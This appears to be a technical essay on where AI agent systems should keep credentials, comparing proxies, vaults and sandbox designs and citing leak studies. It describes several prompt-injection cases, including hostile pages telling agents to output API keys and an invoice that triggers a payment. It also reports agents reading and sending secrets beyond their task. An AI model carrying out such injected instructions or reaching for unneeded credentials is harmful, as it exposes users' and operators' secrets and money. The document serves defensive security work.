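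Stripe also sends the shop signed messages, for example when a payment succeeds, and the shop checks each signature with another secret. The agent's test covers the code that does this check, so a proxy can't do it instead without spoiling the test, and the shop is therefore a consumer of the secret. Stripe issues separate test credentials that move no real money, so the developer can give the sandbox the secret for checking test messages and keep the live one on the production server, leaving each secret with a single consumer.

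### Secrets that exist only during setup

A project may also need a secret before the agent starts, such as a token for downloading private software packages. OpenAI has offered setup-only secrets for this in Codex's cloud service. A setup script can read them, and the service removes them before the agent begins work.

Claude Code's cloud sessions work in nearly the opposite way. A proxy adds stored "network secrets" to the running agent's requests but not to the setup script's, because Claude Code connects to the proxy only after the script has finished. A user who instead puts the package token in an environment variable exposes it to every command the agent runs. Even after the user deletes the variable from the settings, a running session keeps the old value until its virtual machine restarts from a pause or the service rebuilds it.

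Removing the token before the agent starts is safer, because the model has not yet read any hostile text or written any code. But packages often run installation scripts, and a malicious one could copy the token during setup. Setup may also leave the token in a package manager's settings file, where the agent can find it even after the environment variable is erased.

Under the placement rule, the host should preferably download the packages and copy them into the sandbox without the token. Their installation scripts are unreviewed code, so they should run in the sandbox, not on the host. If the download can't be separated from the installation, the operator can run the setup in a temporary container, check the finished files for the token, and pass only those files to the agent's sandbox.

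## The argument for the rule and the objections to it

Following the placement rule takes work. Someone has to run a proxy, request second credentials and separate setup from the agent's own session, when an environment variable would have taken a minute. The effort is worthwhile if four claims hold:

1. The least-trusted tier is more likely than the host to disclose a secret it holds.
2. A stolen secret does more harm than access limited to one session and one destination.
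3. A more trusted tier can usually do the work at an acceptable cost.
4. The trusted host really is safer.

### How secrets leave the least-trusted tier

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* provides the most careful evidence on disclosure. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace and found signs of unsafe credential handling in 3,156. They ran each of those in a container with Claude Code and fake credentials that carried a marker unique to that skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing hostile instructions, such as a web page with an instruction to output the API key. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520, or 3.1% of the original sample, leaked credentials or were malicious.

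Of the 520 skills, 83 were deliberate attacks and 437 leaked through carelessness. The most telling are the 237 careless skills that leaked mainly when the researchers fed them hostile text. Only the text changed between runs, not the skill or the secret. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of hostile text, because a skill joined this group if it leaked in at least one hostile run and no more than one ordinary run. A skill that leaked once under each condition would count.

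Most of the other evidence concerns accidents. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case with no attacker, found by the security company NordLayer. An engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to a GitLab token in a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead. The task required only the GitLab token, so N(*s*) was empty for every other secret in the file.

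Claude Code leaked secrets through a feature meant to spare users repeated questions. It asks before running most commands, and if the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. In early November 2026 the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub, of which 1,122 contained at least one real secret. They held 1,379 distinct secrets in total. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* gives a larger figure, 2,539. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, that total also covers older versions of the file, settings that teams share deliberately, and saved chat transcripts.

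Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports a separate count by GitGuardian, another security company. GitGuardian found 31,088 credentials in everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, and 5,343 of them (about 17%) worked when it detected them.

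Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one, so developers must have made the exposed copies by hand. But GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 instances and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, which suggests that Claude Code wrote those rules. The instruction to Git also applies only on the machine where Claude Code created the file, so it does not protect a copy of the project elsewhere. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, Claude was a co-author of a change to the file.

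A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a sandbox leaks more than a host. The NordLayer and Claude Code accidents happened where the agent could already read the secrets, often on a developer's own machine, so there was no separate host to compare. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports GitGuardian's finding that changes to public code that Claude Code co-wrote that year leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. But the article attributes this to the speed at which people now produce code, and the figure reflects how developers work more than where an agent runs.

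The case for the claim therefore rests mainly on how the tiers work, with the 237 skills as support. Hostile text can steer code in the sandbox, whereas the host only forwards that text. The accidents still matter, because the rule would have made many of them harmless. If the sandbox has only a placeholder, a saved command or a debugging message can expose only the placeholder. Accidents also leave secrets for attackers to collect. In September 2025 Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages, searched its victims' files with a secret scanner.

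### What theft adds to misuse

An attacker who has taken over a sandbox can copy a secret for use elsewhere (theft) or make harmful requests through the agent's legitimate access (misuse). A proxy prevents theft but, as Ubl and Arora acknowledge, it does not prevent misuse while the system is running.

An attacker who has copies of stolen credentials can take time to decide how to use them. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that collected tens of thousands of .env files, with credentials for AI services, cloud platforms, payments and databases. The attackers seem to have tested the credentials and ranked them by usefulness before going further, mostly against financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies.

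An attacker who can use a credential but not copy it can act only while the sandbox is running and only in ways the proxy allows. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in shell settings, .env files and configuration files that any user could read. The new design moves the keys to a proxy beside each agent's container, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but does not get the keys. The proxy also limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

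Some invented figures show how much this could be worth. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of compromising the host in a given year and a 5% chance of compromising the sandbox. Theft of the secret would cost the company $100,000, and misuse would cost $20,000. An attacker on the host can steal the secret in either arrangement, because the host keeps a copy.

| Where the secret is | Expected loss through the host | Expected loss through the sandbox | Total per year |
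|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 5% × 20 = 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Host, with a copy in the sandbox | 0.1% × 100 = 0.1 | 5% × 100 = 5.0 | 5.1 |

Keeping the copy out of the sandbox reduces the expected yearly loss by *p*(*T* − *M*), where *p* is the chance that an attacker compromises the sandbox in a year, *T* is the loss from theft and *M* is the loss from misuse. Here that is 5% × 80, or 4. The host's own risk cancels out because it is the same in both rows.

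If misuse also costs 100, the saving is zero and both totals are 5.1. This makes irreversible payments a hard case. Someone who misuses a token for reading issues loses access when the session ends. But one fraudulent transfer can empty an account, and if the company can't reverse it, ending the session a minute later recovers nothing. An operator who only moves the payment key to the host gains very little protection against this attack.

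### Hardy's confused deputy

The problem of misuse is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

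Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there.

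A credential proxy can be in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. The sandbox determines the request, and the proxy adds authority that the sandbox lacks. The receiving service accepts the valid credential and carries out the request. *CapSeal*'s capabilities reduce this risk by tying the authority to one kind of request, much as Hardy proposed.

Agents add a difficulty that Hardy's compiler did not have. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent may serve the right person and still not know what that person intended, because it may be unable to distinguish their request from instructions in a web page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without the restriction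 that the task is read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service can check the credential, but it cannot tell that the payment request came from an invoice rather than the user.

This payment can go through even if every secret is stored where the placement rule requires, so the rule has to be combined with controls on what the agent may request.

### Permissions, request formats and approval

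One such control is to give the agent less authority. Ubl and Arora recommend that an agent helping one customer get a tool that can reach only that customer's data. A tool that accepts any customer's number is worse, because an injected instruction can change the number.

Anthropic's engineers chose not to rely on narrow permissions alone. They had already seen one guess about a model's limits go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, so they made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, and the resets became useless. That mistake wasted some effort, but a wrong guess about what a model can do with a token could let an attacker in. The same reasoning applies to a proxy, since a more capable model may also find more harmful uses for the requests the proxy permits.

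Permissions also have a limit that better engineering can't remove. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each action against a list of permitted data labels, operations and destinations. An agent that delegates part of a task can pass on only a narrower list. In 90 test conversations, the monitor reduced the leak rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents still completed every task. But the paper also proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't stop leaks to a destination that is permitted and visible to outsiders.

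For example, if an agent may post comments on a public GitHub issue, a helpful comment and one that contains confidential text can have the same label, operation and destination. The monitor then has to allow both or block both, so someone or something must examine the text itself to tell them apart.

Payments suit fixed request formats better, because a program can check a payee and an amount without understanding any text. But common software for building agents leaves this check to the developer. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools or actions an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that changed the payout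 account to the attacker's.

Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate checks five things in turn:

- The operator has listed the tool.
- Restricted values, such as the payee, are on their own lists.
- The amount is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
- The request has a key that guards against repeated payments, if the tool requires one.
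- Nothing else has gone wrong, since any error leads to a refusal.

The amount has to pass a positive test because an early version checked only whether it was above the ceiling, which let the special value "not a number" through. ScopeGate's lists must also come from the operator, and the model must not be able to change them. Otherwise, an injection could add the attacker's account before requesting the payment. A ceiling on each payment doesn't limit the combined amount, so an operator should also set a daily limit.

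Choosing a better model reduces the number of bad requests but does not replace these checks. In a benchmark of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, an injection presented as part of the user's task led cheaper models to attempt the unauthorised action in an average of 60% of trials, compared with 19% for flagship models.

Human approval can catch what a fixed format can't, such as a payment to a genuine supplier for goods nobody ordered. Kenney and colleagues recommend it for actions including transfers, deletions, publication and changes of privilege. It works only if people read what they approve. Claude Code has a "don't ask again" option because people tire of being asked, and the passwords got into the settings files when people chose it. Approval is therefore best kept for rare actions with serious consequences. The program that asks for approval should take the payee and amount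 from the request itself rather than from the model's description, which an attacker may have influenced.

These controls make it worthwhile again to keep the key on the host in the payment example. If they reduce the loss from misuse from 100 to 10, the expected loss with the key on the host falls from 5.1 to 0.6. If the sandbox has a copy of the key, the expected loss stays at 5.1, because a thief can call the payment service directly and avoid the operator's checks. Keeping the key on the host makes those checks hard to get around, and for payments this is a better argument for the rule than preventing theft alone.

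### The cost of working through the host

The host can use most of the credentials discussed so far on the agent's behalf, usually with little delay. When Anthropic moved its harness out of the sandbox, users waited less for the first output, because a session no longer had to start a container before the model could begin.

The greater difficulty is making existing tools work. Ubl and Arora report that few people use the sandboxes in the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor on their own computers, because sandboxing can cause compatibility problems. They find separation more practical in the cloud, where the operator can build a virtual machine to suit the agent's software.

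A proxy that writes HTTP headers also can't supply passwords to the many databases that use their own protocols. In Apiiro's findings, more than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database, and 379 of them were database passwords. A program on the host can open the database connection and run the agent's commands through it, so Cybernews goes too far in concluding that an agent must know the secret to do a job such as a database migration, which changes how a database is organised. But someone has to install and maintain that program, which may not be worth the trouble for a developer whose test database contains nothing of value.

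Strict rules can also lead people to work around them. In a second case NordLayer found, an employee wanted an AI assistant to read pages in Confluence, a system for company documents, but the company's approved connection appeared to block them. The employee asked the assistant whether a new API token would provide another way in. The token worked, so the company's attempt to restrict the agent led to the agent having an additional secret.

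*aiAuthZ* (2026) addresses a similar problem in its design for a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. Many agents have built-in tools that bypass the gateway, so it can't control those calls. The strongest of the paper's three remedies is to keep every secret on the gateway, which leaves those tools without credentials. An employee who can create new tokens can still get around this. A company that adopts the placement rule should therefore restrict who can issue tokens and, more usefully, provide an approved way to do the work.

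### When an attacker reaches the host

Moving secrets to the host puts many of them in one place. With the figures above, a host that keeps one secret has an expected yearly loss of 0.1 from theft on the host. If it keeps 50, the expected loss is 5, the same per secret, but a single theft would cause a loss of 5,000, which a small company might not survive. A store with 50 secrets is also more attractive to attackers, so the chance of theft may rise above 0.1%.

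The host is still the better place by a wide margin. Keeping the secret only in the sandbox has an expected loss of 5. Keeping it only on the host has an expected loss of 1 from misuse, plus 100 times the chance that the host is compromised. The sandbox is therefore better only if that chance exceeds 4%, which is 40 times what the example assumes. The margin shrinks as misuse does more harm, and it disappears for an uncontrolled payment key.

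Even a company that specialises in keeping secrets can be breached, as 1Password was in November 2026. *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that an attacker took over an employee's GitHub account, copied source code, and put malicious code into 1Password's backend services. That code downloaded names, email addresses and other account records for some customers. The attacker also got into the system that builds and releases the company's software, and 1Password had to replace the infrastructure secrets stored there. It has not explained how the attacker gained control of the employee's account.

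The customers' passwords were safe. ITPro's *1Password breach* quotes the company as saying it encrypts vaults with keys that only customers have, so neither 1Password nor an intruder on its servers can read them. The attacker did copy tokens from some invitation and account recovery emails, but these don't work without a second proof, such as a code. TechRadar's *1Password admits major data breach* adds that the company has since replaced the six-digit code with one of ten letters and numbers, which is practically impossible to guess.

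The encryption that protected 1Password's vaults in November would not by itself protect a credential after a broker had decrypted it for use, so this is not proof that a credential broker can survive a breach. 1Password's servers stored encrypted data and never had to read it, but a broker that adds a token to a request must have the token in readable form at that moment. Malicious code in the broker could copy each secret as it passed. 1Password (2026) now offers a credential broker as well, and released a public preview for GitHub Actions in July.

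The breach also undermines the main reason for trusting a host, which is that it runs only code the operator's engineers have reviewed. The attacker's code got onto the host through the account of someone allowed to change the host's code. Similar attacks have come through developers' tools. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) describes how a malicious version of an extension for a popular code editor compromised a GitHub employee's computer in May, and how the attacker took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. Sophos's *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* describes malicious code that searched for GitHub tokens, SSH keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI assistants. Checkmarx makes security scanners and Bitwarden makes a password manager, so people may well install their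 tools on the machine they trust most.

For many developers, the trusted host is a laptop full of editor extensions and downloaded packages. It may still be safer than a sandbox that runs whatever a model writes, but nobody should assume that its risk is as low as 0.1%. An operator with valuable secrets can run the broker on a separate machine with little other software, and give each team or project its own broker so that one break-in does not expose everything. Short-lived credentials give a thief who copies the broker's store less time to use them. These measures take money and effort, and any estimate of what the rule requires should include them.

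### Whether one consumer is too strict a limit

If a service allows only one password per account, and both the least-trusted tier and another tier need it, the rule requires the operator to find another way to do the work or leave it undone.

Refusing the release can be the wrong decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the host uses a supplier's password and the agent's browser needs it too. Releasing it to the page adds an expected loss of 5 a year but allows price lookups that save the company 50, so refusing would cost the company a net 45 a year. These figures would be the same if only the page used the password, so the number of consumers can't be what makes a release too dangerous.

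However, a theft usually does more harm when the secret has a second consumer, because the secret gives access to more and is harder to cancel, which gives the thief more time while someone arranges a replacement. These reasons are strong if the host uses the password to place orders, but weak if the host and the page use it for the same harmless purpose and the company can change it in a minute.

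*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) identifies a related danger. If an agent receives broader authority than its task requires, an attacker who compromises it can do damage well beyond that task. The remedy includes narrower credentials and a record that traces each one back to a person's permission. Where a service can issue separate credentials, operators have little reason to share a secret, and requiring each secret to have only one consumer pushes them to ask for a second credential.

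The limit therefore works better as a default than as an absolute rule. An operator could reasonably make an exception when the service can't issue a second credential, the work clearly justifies the added risk, and someone can replace the secret quickly. That person should replace it after the task and update the host's copy at the same time. An exception is much harder to justify for a secret that can move money irreversibly, because the first misuse may cause the entire loss.

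## Comparing agent architectures by where secrets are held

An engineer can apply the placement rule to a design before anyone builds it, and find out early which secrets would need an exception. For each secret *s*, the reviewer lists the parts of the system that could read it, R(*s*), and the parts that must compute with it, N(*s*). The operator also names a custodian, C(*s*), to store it. Any other reader is excess exposure:

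E(*s*) = R(*s*) − (N(*s*) ∪ C(*s*))

The reviewer has to use the same list of parts for every design. If the list contained only tiers, a system that runs everything in one container would pass, because its single tier both reads and uses every secret. A better method is to work out N(*s*) as if the harness, the generated code and the login page were separate, then check which of them could read *s* in the design as drawn.

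### Three secrets in five designs

Ubl and Arora rank four architectures from least to most secure: no boundaries, secret injection without a sandbox, separate compute, and separate compute with injection. They also discuss a shared sandbox, which contains both the harness and the code the agent generates. The table applies the test to all five, using three of the purchasing agent's secrets.

The harness or a credential proxy can use the model provider's API key and the GitHub token, so generated code needs neither. The supplier's page requires the password, which the harness stores until login. The table applies when the browser runs beside the generated code under the same user account and no secret enters the model's context. It omits the browser, which has to handle the password in every design.

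| Architecture | Who can read the model API key | Who can read the GitHub token | Who can read the supplier password |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boundaries | Harness; code (excess) | Harness; code (excess) | Harness, page; code (excess) |
| Injection without a sandbox | Proxy | Proxy | Harness, page; code (excess) |
| Shared sandbox | Harness; code (excess) | Harness; code (excess) | Harness, page; code (excess) |
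| Separate compute | Harness | Harness | Harness, page; code (excess, during login) |
| Separate compute with injection | Harness | Harness, proxy | Harness, page; code (excess, during login) |

With no boundaries, generated code can read everything the harness can. The harness may ask the user to confirm certain actions, but nothing limits what a tool can do once it is running.

Adding a proxy removes generated code's access to the API key and the GitHub token, and a team can do it without changing the rest of the system. But the two "Proxy" entries are correct only if someone loads the secrets from outside the shared environment. Ubl and Arora have the harness configure the proxy, and in this design generated code has the same access as the harness. If the harness reads the token from an environment variable, the code can too. The code might also be able to add an attacker's server to the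 proxy's list of destinations. An operator who chooses this design should therefore configure the proxy from another account or machine.

The password stays exposed because the proxy only writes request headers. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a similar gap, in which the firewall ignores injection rules on connections to Postgres databases. A database password would therefore need its own column in the table, with the code as an excess reader.

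A shared sandbox does not protect these three secrets, because they are inside it with the generated code. It does protect secrets that stay outside, such as the SSH keys on a developer's laptop, which the task never needed.

Separate compute puts the harness on one machine and generated code on another. In Vercel's version, a new virtual machine starts for each execution and disappears afterwards, so a program can't read anything left by an earlier one. The generated code can no longer read the API key or the token, but it also can't use the token to call GitHub, so the harness has to provide a tool that fetches the issue.

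During the few seconds of the login, another program running under the same account may be able to read the password from the browser's memory. Running the browser in its own container would remove this last unnecessary access to the password. None of Vercel's architectures includes that step, probably because Vercel designed them for agents that write code.

Ubl and Arora call the last design, separate compute with injection, the strongest. Its excess exposure is no lower than that of separate compute alone, and it also lets generated code, including hostile code, make authenticated GitHub requests through the proxy. Injection makes Git and other command-line tools work again without putting a token in the sandbox. The design is therefore the strongest choice for an agent whose generated code has to call authenticated services. If the harness can make all those calls itself, the operator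 is safer without injection.

### Anthropic's harness, sandbox and vault

The first version of Anthropic's hosted service was a shared sandbox. Anthropic took it apart partly for security, but also because a container failure lost the whole session and engineers could hardly investigate a stuck session. Their only way in was to open a shell in the container, which often held a user's data.

The service now has a harness, a sandbox and a vault, which is a store of credentials belonging to one end user. Suppose a developer wants the agent to post to a user's Slack workspace through an MCP server. Anthropic's documentation and the engineers' account together give this path for a call:

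1. The developer saves the user's Slack token in the vault, under the web address of the MCP server, and names the vault when starting a session.
2. The model produces a tool call, and the harness sends it to a proxy with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to look up a credential saved for that server's address. If the vault has none, the proxy tries the connection without one.
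4. The proxy calls the server with the credential. If an OAuth token has expired, Anthropic gets a new one first, provided the developer supplied the means to refresh it.
5. The result goes back to the harness and then to the model.

Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds the Slack token. This is stricter than the placement rule, which allows the harness to hold it, and it means that someone who breaks into the harness doesn't get a collection of users' tokens. The vault also never returns a saved value to the developer. However, if a session names several vaults with a matching credential, the session uses the first match, so a developer who lists two users' vaults could accidentally make the agent post as the wrong person.

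Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the vault encrypts credentials and the proxy decrypts them only on demand. It says the same applies to tokens for command-line tools and GitHub repositories, which is consistent with the evidence that a proxy supplies the Git token.

For command-line tools, the sandbox gets a placeholder. By default, Anthropic replaces it with the real secret in both the headers and the body of a request, which makes possible the public-comment attack that Tracekit Box's one-header limit prevents. Developers can choose to replace it only in headers, which Anthropic describes as the narrower setting and which is enough for most services. The table of readers would be the same under either setting.

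The move also cut the wait for the first output by about 60% in the median case and by more than 90% in the slowest 5% of cases. This speedup came from starting containers only when a session needs one, so it isn't evidence of better security. A service could start containers this way and still put a token in each one, or it could keep every token in a vault and still make users wait.

Other developers of agent software now describe the same choice. Chase (2026), writing for LangChain, contrasts an agent that runs inside its sandbox with one that calls the sandbox as a tool, and lists keeping API keys outside as a benefit of the second. In its guide, OpenAI considers a harness inside the sandbox convenient for prototypes. It expects the sandbox to have some credentials, for package managers or storage, even when the harness is outside. Moving the harness out doesn't show that the sandbox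 needs those remaining credentials, so a reviewer should test the need for each one separately.

### Dividing the trusted side

Some designs go further and divide the secrets among several trusted containers. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs each agent as a group of containers, with one for the agent and one for each MCP server. The containers have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection. Agyn gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's, and never to the agent's.

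For the purchasing agent, the GitHub token would be in the GitHub server's container and nowhere else in the group, so an attacker who took over a different MCP server could not read it. Hostile code in the agent's container could still make requests through the GitHub server, since the two have to communicate.

Under a strict reading of the rule, Agyn still exposes the token to more code than necessary. The MCP server that holds it is a whole program, often written by outsiders, and it processes text from both the model and the service. The server needs GitHub's responses, but a small proxy could add the token to its requests. If the operator can install such a proxy, the MCP server is an excess reader too.

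Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn with four other platforms and give only Agyn full marks for credential isolation. Anthropic's service gets a dash, which can mean either partial support or unknown status, so the comparison is little help in choosing between that service and Agyn.

GitHub's service for running agents also keeps credentials in separate containers, but a coding agent still needs the compilers and scripts already installed on the machine. To avoid reinstalling them in the agent's container, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the machine's entire file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This keeps existing projects working, but the agent could read a secret in any folder left uncovered. Starting with an empty container is safer, because forgetting a folder would leave the agent without a tool instead of exposing a secret.

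### The healthcare fleet

The design in *Caging the Agents* followed an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company, each on its own virtual machine. In March 2026, the audit found four high-severity problems on three of the machines. One agent's shell settings contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. Another machine had an Amazon key in its shell settings. On two machines, every user account could read the file containing all the agent's stored credentials.

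The company corrected all four on the same day by deleting the keys from the shell settings and restricting the files to their owner. This only partly reduced the excess exposure. It removed other user accounts from R(*s*), but code that the agent runs under the owner's account can still read the files. The repair also saved backups of the shell settings, which would still contain the keys, and the paper doesn't mention replacing the keys. Medium-severity findings about .env files in the agents' working folders were still open.

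The full remedy is to keep all of each agent's keys in a sidecar, a proxy that runs beside the agent's container. The container then has no keys to read, so E(*s*) is empty for every secret the sidecar can supply.

The paper's summary describes this architecture as deployed, but its history of the fleet doesn't show that the sidecar was. The three generations of virtual machine went from keys in shell settings to keys in restricted .env files, and the sidecar appears only in the last column, as the target of a migration. The sidecar is a sensible design based on real findings, but the 90 days of operation are not evidence that it works.

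An AI agent called Tony ran the audit, using remote access to all nine machines to search their settings files for exposed secrets. This gave Tony access to secrets that it didn't need and was not the custodian of, so it counts as excess exposure for every key in the fleet. The paper identifies Tony as the most valuable target and suggests that future work look at scanners that are not agents. An ordinary program can search for keys just as well and can't be persuaded to send them elsewhere.

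Agyn separates secrets by tool, and the healthcare design separates them by agent. A break-in at one Agyn tool exposes that tool's secret, while a break-in at a sidecar exposes every key its agent uses. But a sidecar that only checks and forwards requests is a smaller program than an MCP server and should have fewer flaws. An operator with a few very valuable keys could combine the two designs by giving each of those keys its own small proxy.

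### Hiding files on the user's own computer

Many agents run on a personal computer, where moving every secret elsewhere isn't practical, so the harness has to hide credentials that are already on the disk. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 decisions in building a harness, each with its options, their drawbacks and a property that should always hold. Its evidence comes mainly from Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built.

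The entry on hiding credentials separates two kinds of secret. Some are identified by location, such as the folders for SSH keys and cloud logins. Others are identified by file name, such as .env files, which are also ordinary project files. Hiding both kinds everywhere is the strongest option, but it breaks projects because their programs need files like .env to run.

Joshi describes a change that did this and passed a security review. A later check of everyday tasks found that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the project's main environment file. Environment files were also unreadable in projects inside a hidden or synchronised folder. The review had measured only what the change blocked. Joshi's remedy is to run a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change, and this is worth doing for proxies and vaults too.

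Joshi prefers to always hide the fixed login folders and to make access to a project's own secret files a deliberate choice. If the agent can read those files, an injected instruction can make it read them too, but blocking access stops some work. The placement rule is firmer about a live key that a proxy could use, which shouldn't be in the project's files at all. The convenience of letting the agent read a test database's password may well be worth the risk.

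The entry's invariant requires the fixed login folders to be hidden from commands and from every file tool inside the harness, in every mode. Joshi reports that a test run produced a counterexample showing that Crewroom doesn't meet this requirement, but withholds the details. One general weakness the entry lists is that an operating-system sandbox often covers only the commands a harness starts, not the harness's own tools for reading, searching or uploading files. A model that can't print an SSH key with a command may still get it by asking the harness to open the file.

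Joshi scored Crewroom alone, and 14 of the 30 items failed, so this is one builder's report on one unfinished product. The report is still useful evidence because builders have little reason to invent failures of their own. Joshi also concedes that any program running under the user's account outside the sandbox can read whatever the user can, and that only a separate machine prevents this. That is a good reason to protect valuable keys with a separate machine rather than a list of hidden files.

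### Where a design review stops

Crewroom shows the limit of reviewing a design on paper. A reviewer who accepted the invariant as written would leave the harness's file tools out of R(*s*) and find no excess exposure for the SSH keys. Docker's proxy would also have passed, because the key stayed on the host, even though the proxy took its destinations from the wrong list. The table of readers is accurate only if the reviewer knows what each part can reach, which depends on code, settings and defaults that a diagram leaves out.

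Tuttle (2026) makes a similar point about networks in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. A virtual machine can work as designed while data leaves through a path its designers forgot, such as domain name lookups or a list of allowed sites that permits everything when it is empty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that researchers used domain name lookups to get data out of an Amazon sandbox with restricted network access.

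Code running inside a sandbox can detect some of these gaps without special access by checking properties that Kenney and colleagues list. The code should be unable to find the secret, the vault should attach the secret only to requests for the configured destination, and the sandbox should have no cloud identity of its own that could be used instead of the secret. A reviewer can easily overlook that identity because it doesn't appear in any list of stored keys. The healthcare design, for example, lets its audit agents contact Google Cloud's metadata address, which can issue access tokens to programs running on Google's machines. Even if a sidecar held every key in the fleet, those agents might still be able to get a working credential from that address.

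## Testing placement in running systems

An operator can find a forgotten path such as Google's metadata address by running a program in the sandbox that tries to reach it. Tests of a running system also catch faults that a diagram hides, such as the wrong list of destinations in Docker's proxy. For any secret and any tier, a tester needs to answer four questions:

1. Can the tier read the secret?
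2. Can it get the secret back by reflection, because a server repeats the secret in a response?
3. Can it use the secret outside its permitted scope, such as at another host or for a forbidden operation?
4. Does the legitimate task still work?

For the sandbox and the GitHub token, the first three answers should be no and the fourth yes. In an ordinary browser, the supplier's login page has to read the password, so there the tester checks that the password reaches only that page and the supplier's server.

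### Calls that must succeed and calls that must fail

A sandbox with no network connection leaks nothing, but it also does no work. Suppose a tester tries three things from inside a sandbox: an authorised call to GitHub, a search for the token, and a call to a server that is not on the token's list. Four systems would give these results:

| System | Authorised call | Search for the token | Call to the unlisted server |
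|---|---|---|---|
| Broken network | Fails | Finds nothing | Sends nothing |
| Token in an environment variable | Works | Finds the token | Can send the token |
| Proxy that adds the token to every request | Works | Finds nothing | Sends the token |
| Proxy that adds it only for api.github.com | Works | Finds nothing | Sends no token |

Only the last system gives the right result in every column. The test has to include the authorised call, because otherwise the broken network would look just as good. It also has to include the unlisted server to show that the third system gives the token to anyone.

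A test that counts only leaks can also make an agent look safe when it has stopped working. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with made-up passwords and personal records. Each phishing page in the main tests had a genuine counterpart that differed only in its address or security. When the user asked for a login, Claude Opus 4.8 gave information to the phishing page in 31.2% of cases and submitted nothing to the genuine page in 6.6%. When the model only had to sort an inbox, the leak rate fell to 1.8%, but it submitted nothing in 88.3% of the genuine cases.

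The two calls in a pair should differ as little as possible, like Ghosh's two requests, which put the same placeholder in different headers. Because one request works, a dead network can't be the reason the other fails. These two checks take about a tenth of a second each and belong to a set of 13 that runs after every code change. All 13 passed in October 2026. But each covers only one representative case, and Ghosh needed fuzzing to find the unusual request that could carry a secret to the wrong site.

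### Two experiments on Corvic AI's vault

Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. For each outside service, the vault has a record called a connector that ties a stored credential to the service's address. Code in the sandbox has access only to the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the credential to requests after they leave the sandbox. In each of two experiments, the researchers gave the sandbox one connector and ran a fixed list of probes after writing down the expected results.

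The first experiment used a connector for FRED, the Federal Reserve data service. The probes found no secrets in the environment variables, the file where Linux exposes a process's environment, 12 common locations for credential files, or the folders where platforms often mount secrets. Requests to the Amazon and Google metadata addresses timed out after six seconds, so the sandbox could not get a cloud identity that way during the test.

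In the second experiment, code in the sandbox sent GitHub a request for the current account's identity without supplying a token, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity. The researchers also inspected a request that the code had prepared and found no Authorization header. The vault must therefore have added the credential after the code sent the request, where the code could not read it.

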